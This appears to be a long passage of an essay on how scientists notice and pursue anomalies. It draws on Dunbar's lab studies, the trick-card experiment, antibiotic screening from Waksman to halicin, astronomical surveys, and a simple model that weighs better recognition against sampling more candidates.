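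Dunbar's chapter appears to analyse the same four meetings as Baker, since it gives the same 70 experimental conditions, 22 expected results and 176 exchanges about surprises. But Dunbar counts 18 unexpected results, while Baker counts 27. Dunbar seems to have put the other nine in a category for conditions in which the scientists had made no clear prediction. The share of predictions that failed is therefore 45 per cent by Dunbar's coding and 55 per cent by Baker's. Baker warns that the observations were not independent, because a single comment could count towards several results, so her significance tests are only approximate.

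Both analyses found that unexpected results led to new ideas. Dunbar's analysis covered 18 such results. Ten were of a different kind from what the scientists had predicted, and eight of those led to a new hypothesis. The remaining eight results fitted the original hypothesis but were surprising in size, and four of them led to a new hypothesis.

Dunbar also found that early in a project, the scientists ignored anomalies that contradicted only an auxiliary hypothesis, a working assumption made to get the experiment going, and pursued those that contradicted a central belief of their field. Late in a project, they paid attention to all anomalies. This approach saves time, because early results are often messy. But it would work badly for a discovery like that of pulsars, because Bell's "scruff" appeared early in her survey and at first contradicted no central belief of astronomy.

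### Trick cards

Everyone at those meetings already knew which results were odd. Controlled experiments can test the earlier step of noticing that something is odd. The best known is the playing-card experiment that Kuhn used as a model of discovery. The original report, *On the Perception of Incongruity* (Bruner and Postman, 1949), contains much that Kuhn's summary leaves out.

Bruner and Postman showed 28 students five playing cards each, of which one to four had the wrong colour for their suit. They showed each card for longer and longer, from 10 milliseconds up to one second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row. Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise the normal cards and 114 milliseconds to recognise the wrong-coloured ones.

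All but one of the students mistook a trick card for a normal one at least once. Half of them gave a compromise answer for at least one red trick card, such as a purple six of spades or a six of clubs "illuminated by red light". Sixteen became confused, and one of these was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Six students noticed that the symbols seemed upside down, which they were for the suit the students thought they were seeing. Four of the six then identified the card.

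Students recognised trick cards much faster once they had learned that cards could be wrong, but practice with normal cards did not help. They needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card if it was the first card they saw, and 420 if they had seen only normal cards before. After one trick card they needed 230, and after two or three they needed 84.

Bruner and Postman admit that their design could not fully separate the effect of expecting trick cards from the effect of practice. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. By the later figures, a student who saw four trick cards in a row would need an average of about 190 milliseconds per card, which is hard to reconcile with the overall average of 114 milliseconds unless the two sets of averages were calculated differently.

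They concluded that people resist the unexpected and "ward off" seeing it for as long as they can. FORRT, which keeps an online record of replications, lists one re-examination of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with mixed results. Horner and Tung wrote that their findings did not fit the idea of resistance. A less dramatic explanation is that people who get a blurred glimpse of a card guess the most likely card, and red spades are very unlikely. If so, the students, much like the molecular biologists, needed more evidence for an unlikely result than for an expected one. The main difference is that the biologists knew they had a misfit to check, whereas most of the students saw nothing odd at first.

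### When a goal hides the answer

Dunbar suspected that people's goals can blind them as much as their beliefs. In *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (Dunbar, 1989), he gave students a simplified version of a problem whose solution won François Jacob and Jacques Monod a Nobel Prize. The bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only when lactose is present. Jacob and Monod discovered that control genes keep the enzyme genes switched off until lactose arrives.

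Dunbar first taught 20 undergraduates about a different system, in which a control gene switches enzyme production on. He then showed them three new control genes, called I, O and P, and asked how they worked. The students could run 120 different simulated experiments by removing genes and changing the amount of lactose. Normal bacteria produced half as much enzyme as the lactose they received. Bacteria without I always produced 876 units and bacteria without O always produced 527, even with no lactose. Removing P made no difference.

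All 20 students started by looking for a gene that switched production on. They expected production to stop when they removed it, but it never did. They then reacted in one of three ways:

- **Six students lowered the standard.** They decided that the control gene was the one whose removal left the least enzyme. This was P, which did nothing. All six had run at least one experiment that ruled out their answer.
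- **Seven kept looking for the result they wanted.** They tried combination after combination in the hope that production would stop, and eventually gave up.
- **Seven changed the question.** They asked why removing I or O produced so much enzyme. Five of them worked out that these genes held production back.

None of the other 13 students solved the problem. The five who did took no longer than the rest and ran no more experiments, but they chose different ones. The average across all 20 students was about an hour and 16 experiments. Testing the bacteria without lactose gave a strong clue, but the students who settled on P never tried it, because it seemed pointless when looking for something that lactose switches on. Noticing the anomaly mattered because it gave students a reason to run this ordinary experiment.

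Dunbar then changed the puzzle so that P really did switch production on, while I and O still held it back. Although the system was now more complicated, 14 of 20 new students discovered what I and O did, compared with five before, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.01, Fisher's exact test). Nineteen students found the role of P, and 11 of the 14 who worked out I and O had found P's role first. Dunbar interprets this to mean that reaching their first goal freed the students to wonder about the remaining results.

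The second experiment is better evidence than the first, because in the first the students sorted themselves into groups and the more able ones may have chosen the better strategy. It is still not conclusive, since having a real activator for comparison may have made the other two genes easier to understand. The task also differed from real laboratory work in that none of its anomalies were artefacts, so pursuing them was never a waste of time. Dunbar points out that a goal is both useful and limiting because it reduces the number of hypotheses and experiments a person has to consider.

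Experts can also miss something unexpected when they are looking for something else. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to search for lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. Each radiologist examined five chest scans of 100 to 500 images, with about ten nodules per scan. In the last scan, the researchers added a gorilla that was 48 times the size of the average nodule and faded in and out over five images. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 did not report it, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

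The gorilla experiment is a poor guide to how often patients come to harm, because a gorilla is not a medical problem. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that radiologists train to detect problems other than the one they are checking for, and may have specific ways of searching for them. They know what these "incidental findings" look like, so they rarely come across one by pure chance. No such routine would cover a gorilla, which makes it a reasonable model of an unprecedented anomaly. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five studies of this kind in radiology, some of which used objects that a doctor would need to know about, such as a large breast mass.

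For their 2020 article *A Hypothesis Is a Liability*, Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher invented a dataset of people's body mass index and daily step counts that formed a picture of a gorilla when one was plotted against the other. Some of their 33 students had specific hypotheses to test, while others only had to say what they concluded from the data. The students without hypotheses had almost five times the odds of finding the gorilla.

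With so few students, the true effect could be much smaller. The hypotheses concerned averages and correlations, which students can calculate without plotting the data, so some may have missed the gorilla because they never drew the graph. Unlike most real anomalies, the gorilla also has a familiar shape, which makes it easy to recognise once plotted.

### Openness and experience

Scholars differ on what makes a mind "prepared" in Pasteur's sense. Some emphasise openness to ideas from elsewhere, and others deep knowledge of a subject. Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Serendipity in Science*, using a change in how university libraries shelved their journals.

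Until about 1981, North American research libraries generally shelved journals alphabetically by title, except that journals with an organisation's name in the title went under that name. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* was therefore under A, near the *American Midland Naturalist*. New cataloguing rules ended the exception and moved the journal to J, near the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society*. Scientists looking for a journal they knew now walked past different journals to reach it. The change, which applied to 601 of 9,750 English-language journals, had nothing to do with their contents.

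Nahm and colleagues analysed about 2.4 million papers by 523,511 scholars at 115 universities. They first checked whether a journal's new neighbours on the shelf affected what scientists cited. Between 1977 and 1983, scientists who used a journal that moved became less likely to cite the journals near its old position and more likely to cite those near its new one. Both changes were largest for the closest journals. This is good evidence that people came across journals on the shelves.

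The researchers measured openness by the share of a scientist's past citations that went outside the field the scientist cited most. They measured depth of experience by the share of the scientist's own papers in their main field. They measured innovation with an index based on whether later papers cite a work without its predecessors, which suggests that it has replaced them, or together with them, which suggests that it builds on them. A paper with a positive score counted as disruptive.

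On average, the new shelving had no detectable effect on innovation. The estimated increase in the share of disruptive papers was half a percentage point, with a standard error just as large. However, the effect varied with scientists' openness. After the change, the share for the most open scientists rose by about 3 percentage points relative to the least open, compared with an overall share of 39 per cent. For a more typical difference of one standard deviation in openness, the relative gain was about 0.8 points.

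Open scientists also became more likely to cite journals that were new to them. Scientists with greater depth became less likely to do so and cited familiar journals more often, perhaps because they now had more trouble finding what they wanted and fell back on papers they already had. Depth made no significant difference to whether their papers were disruptive.

Nahm and colleagues conclude that a prepared mind is an open one, but their measure of depth makes this weak evidence against the value of experience. A student whose only two papers are both on viruses has the maximum depth, while a professor with sixty papers on viruses out of a hundred has much less, despite knowing far more about the subject. The measure is closer to specialisation than to knowledge, even after the analysis adjusts for the total number of papers.

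Another weakness is that the researchers knew when the library made the change at only 49 of the 115 universities, and assumed 1981 for the rest. That put almost 88 per cent in the same year, leaving few for comparison. If broad-minded scientists became more innovative in the 1980s for some other reason, the researchers could mistake this for an effect of the shelves. The results were similar when they used only universities with known dates, and in a smaller test that compared universities which changed at different times. This makes the finding more credible, but the effect is still small.

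A neighbouring journal also differs from an anomaly because it offers information a scientist was not looking for without contradicting anything. Openness may matter more for borrowing ideas from other fields than for noticing that a plate or a chart looks wrong. Russell Funk, a co-author, later told The Scientist that a prepared mind needs both openness and enough experience to understand why an unexpected observation matters.

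### What makes a good recogniser

The experiments suggest that the most useful experience is experience with anomalies. Students who had seen a few trick cards recognised the next one quickly, but practice with normal cards did not help them. Dunbar thinks working scientists handle surprises better than students do because they have met so many of them. A scientist can spend years in a narrow field without meeting many surprises if the methods there rarely fail, while someone younger who has debugged a lot of unreliable equipment may have met plenty.

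Recognizing anomalies also depends on precise expectations, as Kuhn argued. In the immunology laboratory, at least 21 of the 70 conditions had no clear prediction, so their results could not contradict one. Even the students who found the hidden gorilla without a hypothesis knew that a plot of steps against weight should not look like an animal. Having expectations about the data but no particular question to answer may be the best position for noticing an anomaly.

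Few scientists can work that way all the time, since they need goals to get anything done. One remedy is to return to the unexplained results after meeting the goal, as the students in Dunbar's second experiment did. Another is to show the results to people with different goals. At one meeting of the HIV laboratory, a researcher drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and colleagues restricted, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. The colleagues were less attached to the researcher's conclusions and knew enough to see what was wrong with them.

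Anomalies are also much easier to recognize when experiments are quick to repeat. The molecular biologists followed up three anomalies for every one that ended with a theoretical explanation, which is practical if a repeat takes a week but not if it takes a year. They didn't need to know immediately which anomalies were real, because repeating the experiment eliminated many of the false ones. A laboratory must also accept more false leads when valuable anomalies are rarer.

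These figures suggest roughly how much a conservative system could gain by treating surprises better than scientists do. The molecular biologists followed up 69 per cent of their anomalies. A system that worked as they did but followed up every anomaly would take that step only about 1.45 times as often, which is a small departure from the base distribution at each decision. Even over many decisions, repeating routine experiments could do little harm. If the 69 neglected anomalies were as promising as the rest, the system would add about 23 theoretical explanations to the original 51. The true gain would probably be smaller, because the researchers presumably skipped the least promising anomalies. A much larger gain would have to come from anomalies that nobody at the meetings had noticed.

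## Programmes that sample widely on purpose

Researchers can find more anomalies by examining far more things. From 1939 Selman Waksman, a soil microbiologist at Rutgers University in New Jersey, and his students tested thousands of soil microbes to see whether they stopped bacteria from growing. Each test was routine, and nobody needed a theory to choose the next microbe. Drug companies later screened chemicals in the same way, and astronomers survey the sky in a similar way. Because researchers in these programmes often count what they examine, the programmes come closest to a real trial of broad sampling combined with a means of recognising anomalies.

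### Waksman's screen

The idea came partly from a mistake. In a lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Waksman recalled that soil microbiologists normally dilute a sample about a million times so that the colonies on a plate grow well apart. Occasionally he or an assistant diluted it only a thousand or ten thousand times, and on these crowded plates some colonies clearly inhibited the growth of others nearby. Waksman published a review of such effects in 1937, then concentrated on the actinomycetes, soil bacteria that grow in threads like a mould, which he had studied since 1915.

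*High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery* describes the method, now known as the Waksman platform. The researcher grows soil bacteria on a plate of agar jelly, then covers them with a second layer of agar containing the target bacterium. A clear ring in the upper layer marks a colony that makes something harmful to the target. The researcher grows this colony in liquid and dilutes the liquid in steps to find the lowest concentration that still works. Promising substances then go on to purification and animal tests.

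The first substance Waksman's group purified, actinomycin, killed infected animals as quickly as it killed the bacteria, so they put it aside. Penicillin was by then known to work against many of the bacteria that biologists call gram-positive, after a staining test, so Waksman looked for something that would kill the gram-negative ones. Streptothricin, which he and Boyd Woodruff reported in 1942, did so and cured infected animals, but the animals began to die a week or two later. *History of the streptothricin antibiotics* (Franck and Crofts, 2024) recounts that the drug company Merck tried it on four volunteers before anyone had recognised the delayed effect. All four stopped passing urine but recovered.

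Albert Schatz, Elizabeth Bugie and Waksman announced streptomycin in 1944. The two strains that produced it came from a heavily manured field and a chicken's throat. Both resembled an organism that microbiologists had known for 28 years. Streptomycin was much less toxic than streptothricin and became the first effective drug against tuberculosis.

In *Medicine*, an April 1949 article in Time, Waksman explained that he had simply examined about 10,000 cultures. About 1,000 of them killed bacteria in a first test, and 100 looked promising in later ones. His group isolated ten substances, one of which was streptomycin. The figures are suspiciously round, but *Antibiotic Discovery* also puts the number of strains at well over 10,000. By 1949 the group had examined more than 100,000 cultures and just announced neomycin. Waksman's laboratory eventually isolated 18 antibiotics, of which only streptomycin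 and neomycin came into wide use.

### Why screens kept finding the same antibiotics

Thousands of laboratories copied the method. Waksman noticed that most of them found actinomycin first and streptothricin second. The third antibiotic might be streptomycin or something else.

The laboratories repeated one another's discoveries because some antibiotics are far more common than others. Richard Baltz, who worked on antibiotics at the drug companies Eli Lilly and Cubist, estimated that about 10 per cent of soil actinomycetes make streptothricin and about 1 per cent make streptomycin, while perhaps one strain in several million makes daptomycin, which he helped to develop. Franck and Crofts give a range of 10 to 42 per cent for streptothricin, depending on the collection. *Resistance‐guided isolation and characterization of antibiotic‐producing bacteria from river sediments* gives an estimate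 of one strain in 150,000 for the glycopeptides, the family that includes vancomycin.

| Antibiotic | Share of soil actinomycetes that make it | Producers expected in 10,000 strains |
|---|---|---|
| Streptothricin | 10% or more | 1,000 or more |
| Streptomycin | About 1% | About 100 |
| Any glycopeptide | About 1 in 150,000 | 0.07 |
| Daptomycin | Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million | 0.001 to 0.01 |

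A laboratory that tested 10,000 strains would therefore find streptothricin about a thousand times and almost certainly miss daptomycin. A clear ring on a plate looks much the same whichever compound caused it, so chemists had to do further work to tell whether the compound was already known. They developed quick tests to discard known compounds early, a step called dereplication.

Even so, the number of new antimicrobial compounds reported from *Streptomyces*, the most productive group of actinomycetes, fell rapidly in the late 1980s and 1990s. Researchers had reported 70 to 100 a year in the 1970s and early 1980s. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Researcher Explains Challenges in Finding Novel Antibiotics*, Baltz describes scientists spending a great deal of time and money "only to rediscover the same molecules".

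The soil probably still held many undiscovered antibiotics. A model fitted to the yearly counts suggests that *Streptomyces* can make at least 150,000 antimicrobial compounds, of which researchers had reported about 3 per cent by 1999. In this model, much of the decline comes from reduced screening, because researchers screen less after a year with few discoveries and then find even fewer the next year. The total is a long extrapolation from one curve, and it includes compounds too weak or poisonous to use. Waksman estimated that actinomycetes had yielded more than a thousand substances, of which 50 to 80 were in practical use.

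Researchers can also change what they sample. A microbe that makes an antibiotic has to survive it, so researchers can first expose soil bacteria to a glycopeptide and test only the survivors. This extra step reduces the number of strains needed to find a glycopeptide producer from about 150,000 to about ten. It works only for known families of antibiotics, because researchers cannot select for resistance to an unknown drug.

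Discarding a compound early can also mean losing a useful drug. Eli Lilly stopped developing daptomycin in the early 1990s because it harmed muscle in early trials. Cubist took it over and solved the problem, and US regulators approved the drug in 2003. Waksman had dismissed actinomycin, but one form of it, actinomycin D, became a treatment for a childhood kidney cancer and a standard tool for studying how cells copy genes.

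Even streptothricin may have been undervalued, and screens that automatically discard it would never reveal this. It is a mixture of several forms, and one of them, streptothricin F, is much less poisonous to mice than another common form. Franck and Crofts report that a single dose of streptothricin F reduced the number of drug-resistant bacteria in infected mice about 10,000-fold, with little or no toxicity.

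### Screening with cells and screening with targets

By the 1990s, most drug companies had moved away from tests like Waksman's. In a target-based screen, researchers choose a molecule they believe matters in a disease, usually a protein, and look for chemicals that act on it. In a phenotypic screen, they add chemicals to cells or animals and look for a useful change, whatever its mechanism. A phenotypic screen can work without a correct theory of the disease, so it leaves more room for surprises.

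Two well-known counts differ on whether phenotypic screening or target-based work produces more first-in-class drugs, meaning drugs that work in a way no earlier drug did. In *How Were New Medicines Discovered?* (2011), David Swinney and Jason Anthony examined drugs that US regulators approved between 1999 and 2008. They credited 28 of the 50 first-in-class small-molecule drugs to phenotypic screening and 17 to target-based work. In *The Discovery of First-in-Class Drugs* (2014), Jörg Eder, Richard Sedrani and Christian Wiesmann extended the period to 2013 and credited 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs to target-based work and only eight to phenotypic screening.

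The counts differ partly because Eder and colleagues included 33 target-based biological drugs, such as antibodies, in their 78. The later period also gave target-based projects more time to reach the market. The studies differ most in how they define a phenotypic screen. Eder and colleagues counted a screen as phenotypic only if it tested many compounds with no target in mind. They put another 25 drugs, whose discoverers had started from compounds with known effects, in a separate group. Without the biological drugs, 45 of their drugs began with a target and 33 did not, a much smaller gap.

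Neither count includes the screens that failed, so neither gives a success rate. *Drugs for Bad Bugs* (Payne and colleagues, 2007) provides a partial record for antibiotics. It reports that GlaxoSmithKline ran 70 large screens between 1995 and 2001, 67 of them against chosen bacterial targets, and got five promising compounds. Many chemicals blocked an isolated protein but could not get into a living bacterium. The few screens on whole bacteria did no better, and mostly turned up chemicals that damage any cell's membrane. What the researchers sampled probably mattered at least as much as how they tested it. Waksman's soil microbes had evolved among competing bacteria, while GlaxoSmithKline's library consisted largely of chemicals made for other purposes.

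### Halicin

A computer can now do much of the sampling. For *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Jonathan Stokes and colleagues tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli*, and 120 of them, about 5 per cent, stopped it growing. They trained a neural network on these results to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would do the same, then used the network to rank 6,111 drugs and drug candidates from another library. In the laboratory, 51 of the 99 highest-ranked compounds stopped *E. coli* growing, compared with two of the 63 lowest-ranked.

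One of the 51 was a former candidate diabetes drug with a different structure from existing antibiotics. The researchers named it halicin. It worked in mice against a highly resistant strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a common cause of hospital infections. Halicin was still a preclinical compound in 2025, so its value as a medicine is unproven.

The researchers first tested the 1.6 per cent of the library that the network ranked highest, a fairly mild selection. Of these compounds, 52 per cent worked, which made the network about ten times as efficient as testing compounds without a ranking. The researchers then searched more than 107 million molecules and tested 23, or about one in five million. Eight worked, a success rate of 35 per cent. Selecting thousands of times more strictly did not raise the success rate, but the two searches are not directly comparable because the researchers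 also required the 23 to look unlike known antibiotics.

Halicin is weak evidence about serendipity because Stokes and colleagues were looking for an antibiotic and found one, and only its source was surprising. The network could predict whether a compound would stop *E. coli* growing, but it could not identify any other valuable effects among the 6,111 compounds.

### Estimating what remains in the sky

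Astronomers sample widely by observing in new ways, as other programmes do by collecting new soil samples. Martin Harwit imagined a space with one dimension for each property that a telescope can measure, such as wavelength, sharpness of detail and speed of change. Each instrument covers a small region of this space. Fabian thinks astronomers usually have to go about three times further than before along some dimension to find anything new.

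In 1962 Riccardo Giacconi's team launched a rocket to look for solar X-rays reflected by the Moon. Earlier estimates had suggested that X-rays from other stars would be too faint to detect with the equipment of the time. During the short flight, the team detected a glow from the whole sky and a bright source well away from the Moon. The source, now called Scorpius X-1, was the first found beyond the solar system. The team did not need an unusual idea of what it might find, because nobody had looked there before with a sensitive enough detector.

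Harwit also tried to estimate how much remained to be found. In *Cosmic Discovery* (1981) he listed 43 known phenomena, such as quasars and pulsars, and counted how many astronomers had found independently by very different means. Biologists estimate fish populations with the same logic. Suppose radio astronomers have found 20 phenomena and X-ray astronomers have also found 20, with five on both lists. The X-ray astronomers have found a quarter of the radio list. If they have also found a quarter of everything, there are 80 phenomena in all. From the actual overlap, Harwit concluded that astronomers already knew roughly a third of the total.

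Harwit therefore expected discoveries to slow down. Fabian objects that the argument wrongly gives all phenomena equal weight. When some phenomena are much easier to find than others, this method can give a total that is far too low. Suppose the sky holds ten conspicuous phenomena that everybody finds and 1,000 obscure ones, each of which a group has a 1 per cent chance of finding. Two groups will find about 20 phenomena each, and their lists will share the ten conspicuous ones and hardly anything else. The formula then gives a total of 40, when the true number is 1,010.

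Soil screening went wrong in much the same way. Two laboratories that had both found actinomycin, streptothricin and streptomycin could easily have concluded that little was left, although glycopeptides and daptomycin were still undiscovered in rarer strains. Repeated discoveries are good evidence that a method has exhausted the compounds it finds easily, but much weaker evidence about those it finds rarely and no evidence about those it cannot find.

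### Designing a survey for surprises

Ray Norris, who compared Hubble's discoveries with its goals, has tried to plan for surprises. *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* (Norris, 2016) discusses the Evolutionary Map of the Universe (EMU), a radio survey with a telescope in Western Australia. Norris expected the survey to detect about 70 million galaxies, compared with about 2.5 million radio sources in all previous radio astronomy.

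EMU produces too much data for anyone to look through by eye, as Bell did with her charts. Astronomers have to search it with specific questions in mind, such as how quickly galaxies formed stars at different times. Norris fears that they will answer these questions well but miss everything they did not think to ask about.

He identifies several points at which routine processing could destroy a discovery:

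- **Storage.** The telescope produces about 70 petabytes of data a year, which computers turn into 4 petabytes of images before discarding much of the original. Anything that changes quickly may vanish unless another program looks for it first.
- **Size.** Most of the objects are small, so it is tempting to drop the measurements that are sensitive to large ones. The survey would then be certain to miss any unknown large object.
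- **Interference.** A filter that deletes every sudden strong signal would also delete a real burst from space. Norris recommends checking whether the signal reached the different antennas as it would from a distant source.
- **Shape.** The standard software looks for compact blobs. A large ring with half the strength of the noise at every point would be invisible to the software and to a person, but a program that added up the signal around possible rings could find it easily.

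Norris's remedy is two sets of programs. One looks for objects that do not belong to any known group. The other simulates the data the survey should produce if current theories are right, and compares them with the real data. A mismatch means an error in the simulation or the data, or a discovery. The simulation provides the precise expectation that Kuhn thought necessary for an anomaly.

An early trial went badly. Norris and colleagues hid artificial discoveries, which they called eggs, in real and simulated data and invited machine-learning groups to find them. The groups struggled with astronomers' file formats and the project was short of staff, but Norris thinks the main reason was that "discovering the unexpected is harder than expected".

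Anna Kapińska found EMU's first striking surprise in 2019 while looking through images from the pilot survey by eye. It was a faint ring of radio emission that matched no known type of object. She and her colleagues soon found others, which they named odd radio circles. They also found one in data that another telescope had recorded years earlier.

### Machine searches of archives and collisions

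Computers have since become good at finding unusual objects. In *The Weirdest SDSS Galaxies* (2017), Dalya Baron and Dovi Poznanski describe a program that ranked more than two million galaxies by how unusual their light was. They examined the top 400 themselves. These included galaxies that act as gravitational lenses, galaxies containing exploding stars and galaxies whose gas moves strangely. Earlier searches, each for one kind of object, had found only some of them.

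David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency searched a much larger collection. *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive* (2025) describes their program, which ranks images, shows the highest-ranked ones to a person and learns from that person's judgments. It went through almost 100 million images in two to three days. O'Ryan and Gómez checked its suggestions and found nearly 1,400 anomalous objects, more than 800 of which were missing from the scientific literature. These included 417 merging or interacting galaxies, 86 possible gravitational lenses and 18 "jellyfish" galaxies, which trail streams of gas.

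Most of the new objects were of known kinds, such as merging galaxies, which astronomers have known about for decades. More examples of these are useful mainly for statistics. Several dozen objects fitted no existing category and are the best candidates for a real surprise, but somebody has to find out what they are. The program reduced 100 million images to a number that two people could look through, but follow-up still takes as long as it did for Bell.

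Most searches at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva look for traces of a particular hypothetical particle. In 2023 the ATLAS collaboration reported a broader search, for which it trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct records of ordinary collisions. The network reconstructs unusual collisions badly, so the physicists could identify them by their large reconstruction errors. They looked for signs of new particles in nine combinations of the debris from these collisions and found no significant deviation from known physics.

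A null result like this could mean that there are no new particles within reach, or that they leave traces the network does not flag as unusual. The search also covered only collisions that the detector had saved. Bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second, and automatic filters called triggers immediately discard nearly all the data. If physicists set the triggers to keep only collisions that current theories suggest are interesting, no later program can recover the rest. CMS, another experiment at the collider, has therefore added a trigger that keeps some collisions because they are unusual.

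### What a fixed test cannot register

Every large screen needs a quick test, which will always miss something. Waksman's plates could detect only microbes that grow fast in a laboratory and make plenty of antibiotic there, and most soil bacteria do not grow readily there. The plates would also have missed Prontosil, the first sulphonamide drug, which has no effect on bacteria in a dish because the body has to break it down into the active substance. Gerhard Domagk discovered its value in the 1930s because he tested dyes on infected mice.

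Expectations can narrow a search as much as equipment does. Fabian writes that astronomers took so long to find planets around ordinary stars because they assumed other planetary systems would resemble ours. Jupiter orbits the Sun every 12 years and moves it only slightly. The first planet astronomers found around an ordinary star, in 1995, was about as massive as Jupiter but orbited in four days, which made its star's movement several times larger and much easier to detect.

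A score can also discourage people from pursuing something they have noticed. *AI and Citizen Science for Serendipity* (Ponti, Skarpeti and Kestemont, 2022) describes Foldit, an online game in which members of the public fold proteins for points. Expected solutions tend to score higher, so a player with a promising but unusual idea has to persist through low scores until the idea starts to score well. A quantilizer that ranked moves by the same score would usually exclude the first of these low-scoring moves, even though experienced people sometimes make them.

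Ponti and colleagues also give an example of people going beyond their task. Galaxy Zoo asked volunteers to sort a million galaxies by shape, and some noticed small green blobs that turned out to be a new type of galaxy, now called Green Peas. A program built to copy the volunteers' answers about shape would only have classified the blobs. To copy the discovery, it would also have had to learn from the volunteers' conversations about things the project had not asked them to record.

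## The arithmetic of sampling and recognition

A screening programme can look at more things or get better at noticing what it has found. We can compare these options using the small model below. Its round numbers are invented, so the comparisons matter more than the totals.

### Actions and false leads

Suppose each ordinary action in a laboratory, such as examining one more plate, has a probability p of producing a valuable anomaly and a probability a of producing an artefact. A recogniser, either a person or a program, flags a valuable anomaly with probability r and an artefact with probability f. The laboratory follows up everything the recogniser flags. Each action leads to a recognised discovery with probability pr, so a discovery takes 1/(pr) actions on average. Over that many actions, the recogniser also flags af/(pr) artefacts on average, each of which is a false lead.

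In the table, one action in 10,000 produces a valuable anomaly (p = 0.0001) and half produce an artefact (a = 0.5). An action takes one working day, and a false lead wastes 20.

| | Ordinary recogniser | Better recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a valuable anomaly (r) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of flagging an artefact (f) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Actions per discovery | 50,000 | 12,500 |
| False leads per discovery | 1,250 | About 63 |
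| Working days per discovery | 75,000 | 13,750 |

The better recogniser needs a quarter as many actions and pursues a twentieth as many false leads. It can't reduce the actions much further, because valuable anomalies are so rare that even a perfect recogniser would need 10,000 actions per discovery. A laboratory that already notices one in five of these anomalies can therefore become at most five times as fast by noticing more. There is no such limit on how far it can reduce false leads.

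A laboratory can always raise r by being less choosy, but this also raises f. If it followed up every odd result, it would need only 10,000 actions per discovery but would pursue 5,000 false leads, for a total of 110,000 days, compared with 75,000 for the ordinary recogniser. Throwing away most odd results can therefore be sensible, even though it loses four out of five valuable ones.

Quick checks can reduce the time needed per discovery. Suppose that a repeat takes one day, that a valuable anomaly always recurs and that an artefact has an even chance of recurring each time. (In the molecular biology laboratories that Dunbar studied, a little over half of the surprising results recurred.) The laboratory repeats every odd result up to five times and follows up only those that recur every time. It would then need about 23,000 days per discovery, with no insight. If one artefact in ten recurs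 every time, the total rises to about 34,000 days, which is still less than half what the ordinary recogniser needs.

The model counts only the time that one laboratory wastes, but a false lead can spread to others. *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* reports that scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen tried to repeat 53 high-impact findings in preclinical cancer research and confirmed only six. Researchers had already published many papers that built on some of the failed findings without checking the original claims.

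### A better test or more candidates

The odds that a flagged anomaly is valuable are p/a multiplied by r/f. In the example, p/a is 1 to 5,000. The ordinary recogniser flags valuable anomalies at four times the rate it flags artefacts, which improves the odds to 1 to 1,250. For the better recogniser, this ratio is 80, which improves the odds to about 1 to 63.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, apply the same formula to drug research, multiplying the odds again at each stage from discovery to clinical trials. They wanted to explain why drug research had become so expensive. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years, even though research tools became much faster. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year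 rose perhaps 800-fold.

In their model, each candidate drug has a true value and a score on some test, such as how well it works in mice. Both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. A test with a validity of 1 ranks the candidates perfectly, and one with a validity of 0 ranks them at random. Researchers take forward the candidates that score above a threshold, and the stricter the threshold, the more candidates they have to test for each one that passes.

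Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the selected candidates more than testing ten times as many did. When the correlation was very low, even testing a thousand times as many made hardly any difference.

The effect also appears in the simpler case where researchers pick only the highest-scoring candidate. If value and score are both measured in standard deviations from the average, a candidate's expected value is its score multiplied by the correlation between the two. The highest of 100 scores is about 2.51 on average, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.85. With a correlation of 0.8 and 100 candidates, the chosen candidate's value averages 0.8 × 2.51 = 2.01. With a correlation of 0.5 and 10,000 candidates, it averages 0.5 × 3.85 = 1.93. The weaker test would need about 20,000 candidates to match the stronger test's result with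 100.

Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for a good one. Scannell and Bosley compared one test that had a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, two tests at 0.7 and three at 0.6, when a tenth of the candidates were good and each test passed the top tenth. Finding each good candidate meant screening 14 candidates with the single test, 33 with the pair and 70 with the three. Adding a second test can make the selection worse if it mostly agrees with the first but is only weakly related to the truth, so agreement between two recognisers is weak evidence that either is right.

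Scannell and Bosley suspect that drug research slowed because researchers used up their best tests. A disease with a good laboratory model soon gets a treatment, and researchers move on to diseases with poor models. This is hard to check, because nobody can give thousands of untried chemicals to patients to find out how well a mouse test predicts their response.

Their argument fits the history of accidental drug discoveries. Doctors can watch the effects of only about 1,000 approved drugs, far fewer compounds than a chemical library contains, but they directly see the effects that laboratory tests are meant to predict. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues counted 84 accidental discoveries, 53 of which came from observing patients.

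If candidates' values follow a bell curve, a better test generally helps more than a larger sample, because the best of 10,000 candidates is not hugely better than the best of 100. Breakthroughs may be distributed differently. If only one candidate in 5,000 has any value, a sample of 100 has a 2 per cent chance of containing a valuable one, so even a perfect test will nearly always find nothing. With 10,000 candidates and a test that recognises a valuable one only half the time, the chance of success is about 63 per cent. Scannell and Bosley also tried other distributions, with results that were often similar but sometimes different. Better recognition helps most in a laboratory that already has a fair chance of producing the anomaly.

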